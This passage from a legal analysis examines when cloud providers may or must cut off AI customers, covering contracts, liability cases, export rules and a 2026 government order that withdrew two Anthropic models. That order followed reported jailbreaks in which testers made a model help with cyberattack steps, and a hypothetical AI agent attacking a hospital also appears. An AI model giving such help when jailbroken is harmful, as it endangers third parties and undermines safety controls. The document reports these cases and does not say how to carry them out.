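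A provider might also fail to meet two other conditions for this protection. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a company cannot call material objectionable just to hurt a competitor. Google and SpaceX both rent out chips to companies whose models compete with their own, so a customer could accuse either of acting from that motive. The protection also covers only voluntary action, so it might not cover a provider that was obeying a government order.

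Courts have also disagreed about how far section 230 blocks a claim over a broken promise. For example, if Google promised a customer 24 hours to fix a problem but cut off its service after one hour, the customer could argue that its claim concerns the broken promise, not Google's opinion of its content.

### A suspension in the middle of training

Suppose Halden runs simulated attacks on its own model, and AWS mistakes them for a real attack on another company and suspends Halden halfway through its 60-day training run. Halden had told AWS about the tests the week before and sends the test records within an hour of the suspension, but AWS doesn't reply and leaves the suspension in place for days.

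Halden is in a stronger position than Parler because it denies the breach and can support its denial. Its best argument is that AWS did not "reasonably determine" there was a security risk, since AWS already had the explanation and ignored it. Halden would also argue that AWS breached its duty of good faith by refusing to look at the records.

AWS would reply that the contract doesn't require it to be right. The traffic looked like an attack, failing to stop a real one could have harmed an innocent company, and its staff had to decide within minutes. This is a very good defence of the cutoff during the first hour, but it becomes weaker once AWS has had time to read the records.

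AWS could then point out that nothing in its agreement requires it to lift a suspension, however good the customer's explanation. Halden would answer that the duty of good faith requires it, because a power to suspend over a security risk makes little sense once the risk has gone. Halden probably has the better argument, though a judge might hesitate to impose a deadline for AWS's review that is not in the contract.

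Halden would still find it difficult to get an injunction. AWS would say that Halden's losses are easy to calculate, because the chips cost $720,000 a day and the last checkpoint is safe in storage. Halden would answer that the contract prevents it from recovering most of its losses, and that nobody can reliably estimate how much it loses by releasing a model after its competitors instead of before them. It could also say that AWS would suffer very little from restoring a harmless customer.

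Halden could run out of time to finish training even if the judge agreed with it. If the ruling took ten days, as in Parler's case, Halden would have lost another $7.2 million on idle chips, assuming AWS billed for them. AWS could then end the contract on 30 days' notice, and Halden would need all 30 days to finish training, leaving no time to restart the machines or repeat lost work.

Halden might do better to ask only for a day or two of access to its latest checkpoint and training data, so that it could continue with another provider. AWS would find it hard to explain how that would hurt it, and the judge would not have to force the two companies to keep working together. AWS voluntarily made Parler a similar offer when it promised to preserve Parler's data for the move.

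This smaller request would be much less likely to succeed if AWS had suspended Halden because the model itself seemed dangerous. A judge who was unsure whether it was dangerous would have good reason to deny Halden access to the weights until experts had examined the model.

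## Liability for continuing to serve a customer who breaks the rules

The AWS agreement lets AWS suspend a customer but never requires it to. Any duty a provider has to act comes from outside the contract, and most of those who would enforce it are not parties to the contract. They might include a hospital that a customer's model attacked, a novelist whose books a customer copied, or a government whose export rules a customer evaded.

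US law gives them four main grounds.

| Ground | What the provider must have done | What it must have known or intended |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Owed the victim a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm | Nothing, if a reasonable provider would have foreseen the harm |
| Aiding and abetting | Given substantial help to someone else's wrongful act | It knew of the wrong and consciously took part in it |
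| Contributory copyright infringement | Encouraged customers to infringe, or sold a service tailored to infringement | It intended customers to use the service to infringe |
| Export offence involving AI training | Supplied chips or services without a required licence | It knew, or was aware of a high probability, that the model was for weapons or military intelligence |

A negligence claim does not require proof of knowledge, but US courts do not generally require a business to protect strangers from its customers unless it has a special relationship with one or the other. Whether a cloud provider has such a relationship with an AI customer is largely untested. The hospital would argue that the provider could have stopped the attack in seconds and had reserved the right to do so. The provider would reply that having the right to suspend Halden did not oblige it to act.

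### Actual knowledge, reason to know and wilful blindness

A provider has actual knowledge when it is aware of the fact itself, for example when one of its security engineers sees in the logs that Halden's agent is entering the hospital's network with a stolen password.

A provider has reason to know something when it holds information from which a reasonable company would infer it, even if nobody at the provider has done so. Suppose a customer in Singapore rents 5,000 chips to train a model on radar images and asks the provider to send the bills to a missile manufacturer in China. If the sales staff file the request without thinking about it, the provider has reason to know that the model may be for military use, but no actual knowledge.

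Wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Ochoa (2026) sets out this test, which comes from the patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. A provider would meet both conditions if its head of compliance suspected the Singapore customer and cancelled a check on its owners to avoid learning the result. Carelessness or knowingly running a substantial risk is not enough.

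An ordinary privacy policy would not normally count as wilful blindness, because an IaaS provider that never inspects any customer's training data is not trying to avoid learning about a particular customer. A provider that began to suspect a customer and then told its staff to stop keeping records on that account would be harder to defend.

Export law uses a broader standard. "Knowledge" covers both actual knowledge and reason to know, according to A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded*. It also includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, so the government does not have to prove that the provider took steps to avoid learning it.

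### Twitter v. Taamneh

On New Year's Day 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under the US Antiterrorism Act, which lets victims claim damages from anyone who aids and abets a terrorist attack. They argued that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and had done too little to stop it. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

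The Court took its test from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a case about a woman who laundered the proceeds of a man's burglaries. He killed someone during one of them, and she was liable for the death although she was not there, because she had systematically helped with every burglary. The test requires that someone committed a wrongful act, that the defendant was generally aware of its role in the wrongdoing, and that the defendant knowingly gave substantial help. Courts weigh knowledge and help together, so weak evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other.

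The Alassaf family satisfied the first two parts but not the third. The companies had treated ISIS like their billion other users, and nobody alleged that the gunman had used their platforms to plan the attack. The family's case rested on the companies' failure to act, but the family could not identify any duty to terminate customers who used a service for illegal ends. The Court accepted that such a duty might exist in other situations, but said that even if it had applied here, inaction so remote from the attack would not have amounted to aiding and abetting.

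The opinion leaves room for claims against a provider that supplies a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that an attack is foreseeable. The Court cited a 1943 case about a company that mailed a customer far more morphine than normal. A cloud provider might come close to such conduct if it set up a special cluster for a customer it knew to be a criminal group, or sold that group a model built to break into networks.

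*Taamneh* concerned civil damages. A separate criminal law forbids "material support" to designated terrorist organisations. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* points out that the Court read that law much more broadly in 2010. A provider that knowingly rented machines to ISIS could therefore commit a crime even if it had nothing to do with any attack.

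### Cox v. Sony

In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were illegally sharing music. Cox's 13-strike policy began with polite requests. Over those two years, Cox closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, partly because Cox had kept serving known infringers to avoid losing revenue.

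On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. As Ochoa explains, all nine justices agreed on the result, and seven joined an opinion that makes a provider liable only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement, or that the service was tailored to infringement and had no substantial lawful use. A provider is not liable merely because it knew about the infringement and failed to close the account.

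If a novelist proved to Halden's provider that Halden was training on pirated books, and the provider kept the machines running, the provider would probably not be liable for contributory infringement, because rented chips have many lawful uses.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have kept aiding and abetting as another basis for liability, though they thought Cox lacked the necessary intent. Holland & Knight (2026) read the majority opinion as potentially ruling out that basis in copyright cases. Ochoa objects that the majority treated a service like a product. The maker of a video recorder has no contact with the buyer after the sale, but a service provider deals with its customers continuously and can stop serving one once it learns what that customer is doing. The objection is even stronger for cloud providers, which usually know more about an AI developer renting thousands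 of chips than Cox knew about a household.

Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two early rulings that suggest where the protection may end. In one, authors alleged that Nvidia gave customers small programs for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. Nvidia replied that its AI toolkit as a whole was for general use, but the judge let the claim proceed because those programs plausibly had no lawful purpose. A managed training platform with a button for importing the same dataset could face a similar claim.

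In the other case, a photographer said Twitter had ignored more than 100 notices about specific pictures. The judge let the claim proceed, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that intent can be shown in only two ways, and a higher court might not accept it. Both judges had to assume the allegations were true, so neither ruling establishes that the company did anything wrong.

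### When a victim complains to the provider

Suppose the hospital sends logs to Halden's provider showing that Halden's model is directing an attack on the hospital's network, and the provider does nothing for a week. *Cox* is a copyright case, so it would not decide the hospital's claim. Under *Taamneh*, the provider could argue that it rented Halden ordinary machines on ordinary terms and had no wish to help with an attack, and it would have a good chance of winning.

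The hospital would still have a better case than the Alassaf family had. It could connect the provider's machines to this particular attack, and its letter identified one customer out of thousands. Its case would be stronger if the provider's engineers had helped set up the agent, or if a manager had read the logs and kept Halden online to keep collecting its fees. A provider that answers the letter, questions Halden and records its reasons is much safer than one that ignores the letter, even if it suspends no one.

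Close involvement with a customer can expose a cloud company to liability, as a federal case in Florida shows. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss most of the claims. The judge remarked that Google allegedly had a "considerable level of involvement" in Character Technologies' model, including by giving it access to Google Cloud's infrastructure, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

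NetChoice (2025), a technology industry group, told the court that the ruling exposed cloud providers to liability for ordinary business services and conflicted with *Taamneh*. That probably overstates the risk to a provider that only rents out machines, since Garcia also alleged that Character's founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, was more concerned about model makers. On Goldman's reading, anyone who lets another company build a product on its model might be liable without fault, or strictly liable, for harm the product causes. If so, Halden would face a greater liability risk than its cloud provider.

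### The European hosting exemption

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 protects a host from liability for information it stores at a customer's request. The host loses this protection if it has actual knowledge of illegal activity or illegal content and does not act quickly to remove it or block access. For damages claims, the host need only have known of facts that made the illegality apparent. A complaint gives the host actual knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination.

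The Act does not require hosts to monitor everything they store, and a host does not lose its protection merely because it searches for illegal material in good faith. Losing the protection removes a defence, but the victim must still prove a claim under national or other EU law to hold the host liable.

The Act lists cloud computing among hosting services, but it does not settle how far the exemption covers a training run. Halden's training data and saved weights are information the provider stores for Halden, so the exemption fits them fairly well. On some views, weights can be unlawful. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained unlawful copies of song lyrics, though the decision was open to appeal.

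Computation differs from storage because the provider is supplying processing power. If Halden were training a model for an illegal purpose on legal data, a victim could argue that the exemption did not apply because the claim had nothing to do with stored information. The provider could answer that storing and processing the data are parts of one cloud service. Even if that argument succeeded, the provider might lose its protection if it knew the illegal purpose, because the Act refers to illegal activity as well as content.

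A hosted model service has a weaker claim to the exemption because the provider runs the model that generates the answer, even though the law firm supplies the prompt.

### The US export guidance of May 2025

US export controls give a provider much stronger reasons to act on what it knows. On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) listed three activities that may require a licence when a company trains AI models for customers with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes:

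- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them for such training;
- transferring chips that a provider already has to that use;
- giving any support or performing any service that may assist the training, if the person doing so is a "U.S. person", which includes US companies.

The third activity covers an American cloud provider even if it never ships a chip. In each case, the licence requirement depends on knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would not meet that condition. The November 2026 licence rule, by contrast, depends on how much computing an overseas data centre sells to companies from these countries.

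The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published the same day, lists eleven warning signs. They are mainly for chip sellers, but a cloud provider can use most of them to assess its own customers.

| Subject | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Purchases | The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or received many more afterwards |
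| Address and ownership | A home address, for more chips than one person could need; an unknown installation site or undisclosed parent company; an address close to that of a company on a US restricted list; a virtual office or shipping firm as the supposed user; an address in a country for which the chips need a licence |
| Business | Little or no presence online, or suspicious differences between language versions of the website; recipients, such as freight forwarders, that would not normally need many chips |
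| Data centre | It cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling or space to run the chips |
| Cloud users | A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users do not have their headquarters in China |

One sign alone proves little, since any AI company founded after October 2022 will show the first one. The bureau recommends finding out who owns a new customer, asking what it will use the chips for and getting a signed statement. It also recommends extra scrutiny of data centres that can power more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. That is about 7,000 chips at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, so the site running Halden's 10,000 chips would exceed the threshold.

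Companies may not "self-blind", or avoid information to escape a licence requirement. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* warned that the policy statement puts cloud providers on notice about Chinese customers, which may allow the bureau to treat the providers as having knowledge in some cases. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* expected future cases to rely on awareness of a high probability. A provider that sees several warning signs and asks no questions therefore takes a serious risk.

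The bureau may also put foreign providers on its Entity List, which restricts their access to US technology, even if they have broken no rule. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) observed that this could punish companies that lacked the knowledge an offence requires. A cloud provider that can no longer buy advanced chips may not stay in business for long, so foreign providers have good reason to drop a suspicious customer before anyone can prove a violation.

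### Gatekeeper theory

These grounds cover separate kinds of harm and don't provide a general rule for when the law should make a provider responsible for its customers. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when people should be liable for misconduct that they could prevent but neither commit nor mainly profit from. The standard examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A person in this position is a gatekeeper if the wrongdoer needs their cooperation and the person can refuse it.

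Kraakman's case for gatekeeper liability has four premises, and cloud providers satisfy some better than others.

**The case for punishing a provider is stronger when penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter serious misconduct.** Halden has an address and assets, so a regulator can fine it and has less need to punish its provider. The need is much greater when the wrongdoer is a foreign front company or a thief using a stolen account, since neither may ever appear in court.

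**Providers have too little reason of their own to intervene.** They try to stop attacks that damage their machines or reputation, but they have much less reason to act when the harm falls on third parties and the customer pays well. SpaceX, for instance, may soon get about half its revenue from one customer, Anthropic.

**Gatekeepers can reliably prevent the misconduct, whatever other options the wrongdoer has.** Few companies can supply the chips for one of the largest training runs, so they could stop it if they all refused. Cutting off a finished model is less likely to work, because its owner can quickly move it elsewhere.

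**The law can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.** Checking who owns a company is fairly cheap. Predicting what an IaaS customer's model will do is expensive and often impossible without reading private data. Automated screening also raises many false alarms. A hosted model service can detect misuse more cheaply.

The theory therefore supports fairly narrow duties. It makes sense to hold providers responsible for checking the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing, and to hold hosted model services responsible for dealing with obvious abuse. A general duty to prevent harm by every customer does not satisfy the third and fourth premises.

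*A Gatekeeper Approach to Product Liability for Amazon* (Martin, 2021) applies the gatekeeper approach to Amazon's online marketplace. Amazon had routinely avoided liability for other companies' defective products because it did not meet the legal definition of a seller. The comparison is useful for hosted model services, which resemble a marketplace because customers choose among models from several makers. It is less useful for IaaS, where the provider may never find out what the customer has built.

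### Would liability lead to too many cut-offs?

A provider that is liable only for failing to cut off customers will tend to cut them off too readily. Suppose it makes $100,000 a year in profit from one customer and would owe $50 million if that customer's model caused a disaster. The provider saves money by dropping the customer whenever it thinks the chance of a disaster in the coming year is above 0.2%.

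If the cut-off would also cost the customer $2 million, the total cost is $2.1 million, and a cut-off does more good than harm only when the risk is above 4.2%. But the provider will ignore most of the customer's loss, because its contract excludes or caps what the customer can recover for a wrongful suspension. It will therefore drop every customer whose risk is between 0.2% and 4.2%, even though keeping them would be better overall.

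Liability of this size, however, would do too little to make providers cut off their largest customers. A provider that earned $1 billion a year from one developer would rather pay the $50 million than lose the business. The burden would fall mainly on small companies and on those whose research merely looks dangerous.

Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, discuss how stricter liability rules can change a platform's prices, terms, business model and investments. In response to such rules, a cloud provider might also raise its prices, demand that customers cover its losses, or stop collecting information that could later prove what it knew.

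#### A safe harbour for good-faith action

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. A rule that protects only providers that suspend customers in good faith makes wrongful suspensions more likely, because it removes one of the few remaining deterrents. A better rule would also protect a provider that investigates a complaint properly and decides to keep the customer.

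With that protection, the provider in the example would spend $20,000 on an investigation rather than give up $100,000 in profit. It would still drop the law firm that pays $500 a month, because no investigation would be worth the money. Small customers would need cheaper investigations or a separate right to a hearing.

Since 1998, US copyright law has had a safe harbour for hosts that remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice and have a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers. It does not require them to monitor their customers. The internet provider Cox lost this protection because an appeals court found it had not reasonably carried out such a policy, but it then won in the Supreme Court without the safe harbour. Justice Sotomayor complained that the ruling "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because internet access providers no longer face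 enough liability to need it. Lawmakers who wanted to use a safe harbour to influence cloud providers would first have to create a real risk of liability for AI harms.

#### A duty to report instead of a duty to cut off

US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they discover, but not to search for it. A similar duty to report dangerous AI use would leave the customer online while an authority investigated. *From Compute to Coercion*, a 2026 paper on covert cyber and influence operations, proposes that states regulate cloud providers in proportion to the severity of the risk, what the provider knows and how much control it has. Its possible measures include reporting defined high-risk activity as well as targeted suspension.

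False alarms would do much less damage under this system, but they would still take time to review. In the earlier screening example, the software flagged about 509 workloads, of which nine or ten were real breaches. If an official spent four hours on each flag, the reviews would take about 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. The government would also receive details of innocent customers' work, possibly without those customers being told.

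Reporting a customer to the authority also proves that the provider knew about the problem. The provider might still cut off the customer after reporting it, unless the law protected the provider from liability while the authority investigated.

#### Liability only after official notice

A third possibility is to make a provider liable only if it keeps serving a customer after a court or regulator has told it to stop. The provider would not have to judge complaints from competitors or activists, and the customer would know which authority's decision to challenge. This also fits *Taamneh*, in which the Court observed that legislatures have apparently passed statutes when they wanted to require such companies to remove content.

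Its main weakness is that an AI agent can do great damage in the hours before an official reads the first complaint. Under a strict version of the rule, a provider could watch the hospital attack in its own logs and do nothing without being liable. A legislature could deal with this by making an exception for cases where the provider has actual knowledge of a serious attack in progress. The provider would then have to block only the workload or credentials involved. A "reason to know" standard would be too low, because providers would again have to guess which customers might be dangerous.

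## Cut-offs ordered by a government, and the limits on such orders

When a government orders a cut-off, the provider no longer has to judge its customer, but it has much less room to be lenient. A wilful breach of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, a far stronger threat than a contract claim with a liability cap.

The US government used export law in two ways in 2026. In June, the Commerce Department sent a letter to one company, Anthropic, which then withdrew two AI models worldwide. In November, the department issued a general rule on renting advanced chips to companies from China and some other countries.

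### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that the United States barred them from buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that export law did not cover renting out computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The bureau's interim final rule on remote access, in force since 19 November, greatly narrows that exclusion.

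The rule's licence requirement applies to the chips, not to the rental of their computing power, though news reports often describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, and the data centre's location makes no difference.

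The rule can also apply to a data centre long after it bought its chips. If it starts serving a Chinese customer above the threshold, that change of use requires a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media companies are exempt.

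A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who the data centre's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

#### How many chips reach the threshold

Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Most chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length makes speeds measured at different lengths easier to compare.

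Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, and it takes 758 of these chips to exceed the threshold. They usually come in servers of eight, so the 95th server would take a data centre over the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 would be enough.

At the $3 an hour that Halden pays per chip, 758 chips would cost about $1.6 million a month, so the rule also covers developers much smaller than the largest ones. If Halden's 10,000 chips were H100s, they would amount to about 13 times the threshold.

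With 757 H100s, a Chinese customer could still perform a little under 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year, assuming the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. That is about a quarter of the operations Meta used to train Llama 3 405B.

A customer could try to stay below the threshold by spreading its chips over several sites, so the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A customer could hardly split a training run without linking the sites, but it could answer users' requests from unlinked sites, because each can run its own copy of a finished model. Three unlinked sites with 700 H100s each might all stay below the threshold, although the bureau could treat a deliberate split as evasion.

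The count appears to apply to the whole data centre rather than to each customer. If so, two unrelated Chinese companies that each rented 400 H100s in the same building would together exceed the threshold, and the provider would have to drop one customer, reduce both rentals or apply for a licence.

#### A licence or the end of a contract

The rule does not order any provider to cut off a customer. A data centre that was already supplying significant computing power to these companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise, the Bureau of Industry and Security says, it will "face future export restrictions". The bureau will consider each application individually and has not promised to approve any.

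Suppose a Malaysian provider has rented 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer for three years. It can apply for a licence, reduce the customer to 757 chips, or end the service. The reduction would remove 62% of the customer's chips and probably break the contract. Waiting for a licence is also risky, because if the contract requires 30 days' notice, the provider must give notice by 18 January to end the service on time, possibly before it knows whether it will get the licence.

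The customer could argue that the law does not require a cut-off. The chips reached Malaysia legally, and the stated penalty is difficulty getting more. On that view, the provider is breaking its contract to protect its future supply. The provider would reply that it "must" obtain a licence to continue. It probably has the better argument if it applied and the bureau refused, but a court might well ask a provider that never applied to explain why.

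The legal position of older services is also unclear because the government's position has changed. Guidance issued in May by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop their existing use of chips. The November rule is harsher on some past arrangements, though Morrison Foerster calls its claims about them "contestable". A provider that relied on the May guidance therefore has a reasonable defence for what it did before November, but that defence would be weak if it ignored the February deadline.

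Some companies have gone further than the rule requires. Sellers of Nvidia chips have told smaller cloud providers that they will not supply any chips if any of the computing power goes to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report described in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia had refused to sell only to providers that rented more than half of their chips to such companies. A Chinese university that wanted 50 chips would be far below the legal threshold but might still not find a provider.

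#### What Chinese developers may lose

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one source said the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. The model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. It is therefore hard to say how much of the delay comes from the chip rule.

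Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible setback at up to nine months. Such estimates depend on the rule working. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the analysis firm SemiAnalysis says restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China itself. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about a million chips. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies may train their models at home and use overseas chips to answer users' requests, which fits the way the rule treats linked data centres.

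Providers are losing business as well. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Data centres in Asia are looking for American customers, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The 7% fall suggests that providers can find other customers, though not always at the old price.

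### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was widely available, while Mythos 5 was restricted mostly to organisations Anthropic had vetted. Three days later, the Commerce Department told the company in a letter to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the letter.

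The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. Jassy told them that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information that could help in cyberattacks, according to Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*. The cloud provider's warning had a far greater effect than blocking its own customers' access to the model would have had.

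#### Two accounts of the dispute

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote on X that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had refused. By the government's account, Anthropic had a chance to solve the problem before the government used its legal power.

Anthropic called the order the result of a misunderstanding. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak that worked in a narrow set of cases. According to DW, Anthropic also said its own tests had found only a few bugs, all already known.

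Some independent evidence suggested that the problem was more serious than that. Xander Davies, who leads a testing team at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote on 9 June that the team had developed a jailbreak within a few hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Davies described this as substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak. Nobody has established that the British tests influenced the order.

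Even if the government was right about the danger, a limit based on nationality was an odd remedy, because it would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak while shutting out a British researcher who was trying to fix it. The limit makes more sense given that the order relied on export law, which controls what foreigners receive and can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

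#### From a nationality limit to a worldwide shutdown

The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. It did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

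A customer's country does not reliably indicate its users' nationality. An American law firm may employ a Canadian lawyer, and the whole firm may share one API key. Some requests come from software that runs with nobody present. To follow the order precisely, Anthropic would have needed the firm to check its staff and prevent the Canadian lawyer from using the model.

Each user lost access abruptly. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a program that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute on the evening of 12 June. The program received an answer at 9:57 p.m. Washington time and, at 9:59, an error message that recommended an older model.

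Customers who used the models through a cloud had even less influence. The government had written to Anthropic, so neither AWS nor Google could offer the law firm an appeal. Even if an all-American firm objected that the order did not apply to it, AWS's standard terms let AWS end a contract immediately because of a government request or the loss of a technology partner, and no contract term described so far entitles a customer to a particular model. The firm would probably have had to switch to another model and accept the cost.

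Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 early under a separate government approval. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The next day, 19 days after the shutdown, Anthropic began restoring general access, starting with its own services. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, lists AWS and Google Cloud separately and warns businesses to expect new safeguards and changes to access.

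Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Checking nationality in advance would let a developer respond to another order by cutting off only foreign users, so American users would keep their access. It would also make it much easier for a government to exclude foreigners, since officials would no longer have to worry about cutting off everyone else.

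### Proposals for standing powers

The June letter dealt with one company, and the November rule deals with certain foreign customers. Several proposals would give governments a more permanent way to make providers stop AI work.

| Proposal | What a provider would have to do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal on customer identification, 2024 | Identify foreign customers, report large training runs, and refuse or restrict accounts when Commerce orders it | Never adopted |
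| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a very large model, and be able to shut their work down promptly | Vetoed |
| Remote Access Security Act | Follow any licence rules that Commerce makes for remote access | Passed by the House, not yet law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Probably stop hosting work that the ban made illegal | Introduced, not law |

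The 2024 Commerce proposal is best known for the identity check described earlier, but its "special measures" would have mattered more to a customer facing a cut-off. If foreigners were using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, the Commerce Secretary could have told providers to close or restrict the accounts of a particular person or of customers in a whole country. An innocent company in that country could then have lost its service because of what others there did.

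SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down everything a customer used to train or run models. The requirement covered anyone operating a cluster capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers, and applied when a customer rented enough of that power to train a model covered by the bill. The operator would also have had to record who the customer was and why it wanted the machines, and keep the records for seven years. The bill did not specify when an operator had to shut a customer down, so most decisions to do so would still have depended on the contract or a court order.

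Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. The objection is weaker against the duty on cluster operators, because they can recognise very large training runs most easily. But the legislature left that duty out of the law on advanced AI that California passed in 2025.

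The Remote Access Security Act would fill a gap in the Commerce Department's powers by letting it regulate remote access to American technology. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that controls on physical exports did not cover such access, so China could use the technology through the cloud. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that the House has passed the bill. The bill would not cut anyone off directly, but a provider in Texas could need a licence to serve a customer in Shanghai even if no chip was exported.

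The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A pause would be hard to enforce without the help of cloud providers, which would at least have to avoid knowingly helping customers break it. Providers would also need a workable definition of the forbidden traits, which an IaaS provider could not easily detect.

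The House bill on shutdown orders from the Department of Homeland Security has an important advantage because it puts the duty on developers. A developer such as Halden can stop one model and leave its others running, whereas its cloud provider may have to stop them all.

### Legal authority and court review

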